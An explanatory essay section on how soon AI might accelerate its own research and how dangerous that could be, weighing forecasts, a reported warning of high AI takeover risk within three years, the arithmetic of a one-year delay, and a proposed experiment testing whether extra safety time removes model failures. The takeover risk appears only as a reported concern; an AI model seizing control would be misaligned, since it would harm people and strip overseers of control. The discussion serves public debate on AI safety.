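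### How soon, and how dangerous

Haste would do the most harm if AI began to accelerate its own progress without more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this hadn't happened yet. They calculated roughly that, for it to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, would have to make AI research 15% more productive. Over the previous year and a half, the gain per point was at most about 9%, though they think it has been rising.

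Forecasts published since then mostly point to an early date. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project said AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil, another Mechanize founder, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. These are informed guesses, and the AI Futures Project had sharply moved its dates forward, which is a reason not to rely on any particular year.

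There is no agreed estimate of the danger. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. A takeover might not kill everyone, and he didn't give a number there. Barnett thinks the chance that AI directly causes human extinction is very low.

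A delay is easier to justify if you estimate the risk to be high. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay has to remove about 0.37 percentage points of risk to be worth it. That is only about a twenty-seventh of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, but more than a third for someone who puts it at 1%. If the risk is 0.3%, no one-year delay could be worth it on these assumptions, because even removing all the risk would not be enough.

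Even a very high risk is no reason to wait if waiting doesn't lower it. The most useful thing to measure would therefore be how much an extra year of safety work reduces the danger. Barnett thinks a delay would hardly help, while Amodei thinks a year or two could help enormously. They could disagree about this even if they cared equally about today's patients.

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction directly, but researchers could measure how much extra time improves safety. They could give similar teams three months or a year to make copies of the same model safe, then have outsiders test the results in situations the teams hadn't seen. If the extra nine months removed most of the serious failures, the case for delay would be much stronger. If they removed hardly any, Barnett would have a good argument for spending the time on cures. Neither result would be conclusive, because methods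 that work on today's models may fail on a superintelligence, and a careful team's progress does little good if a careless rival launches first.
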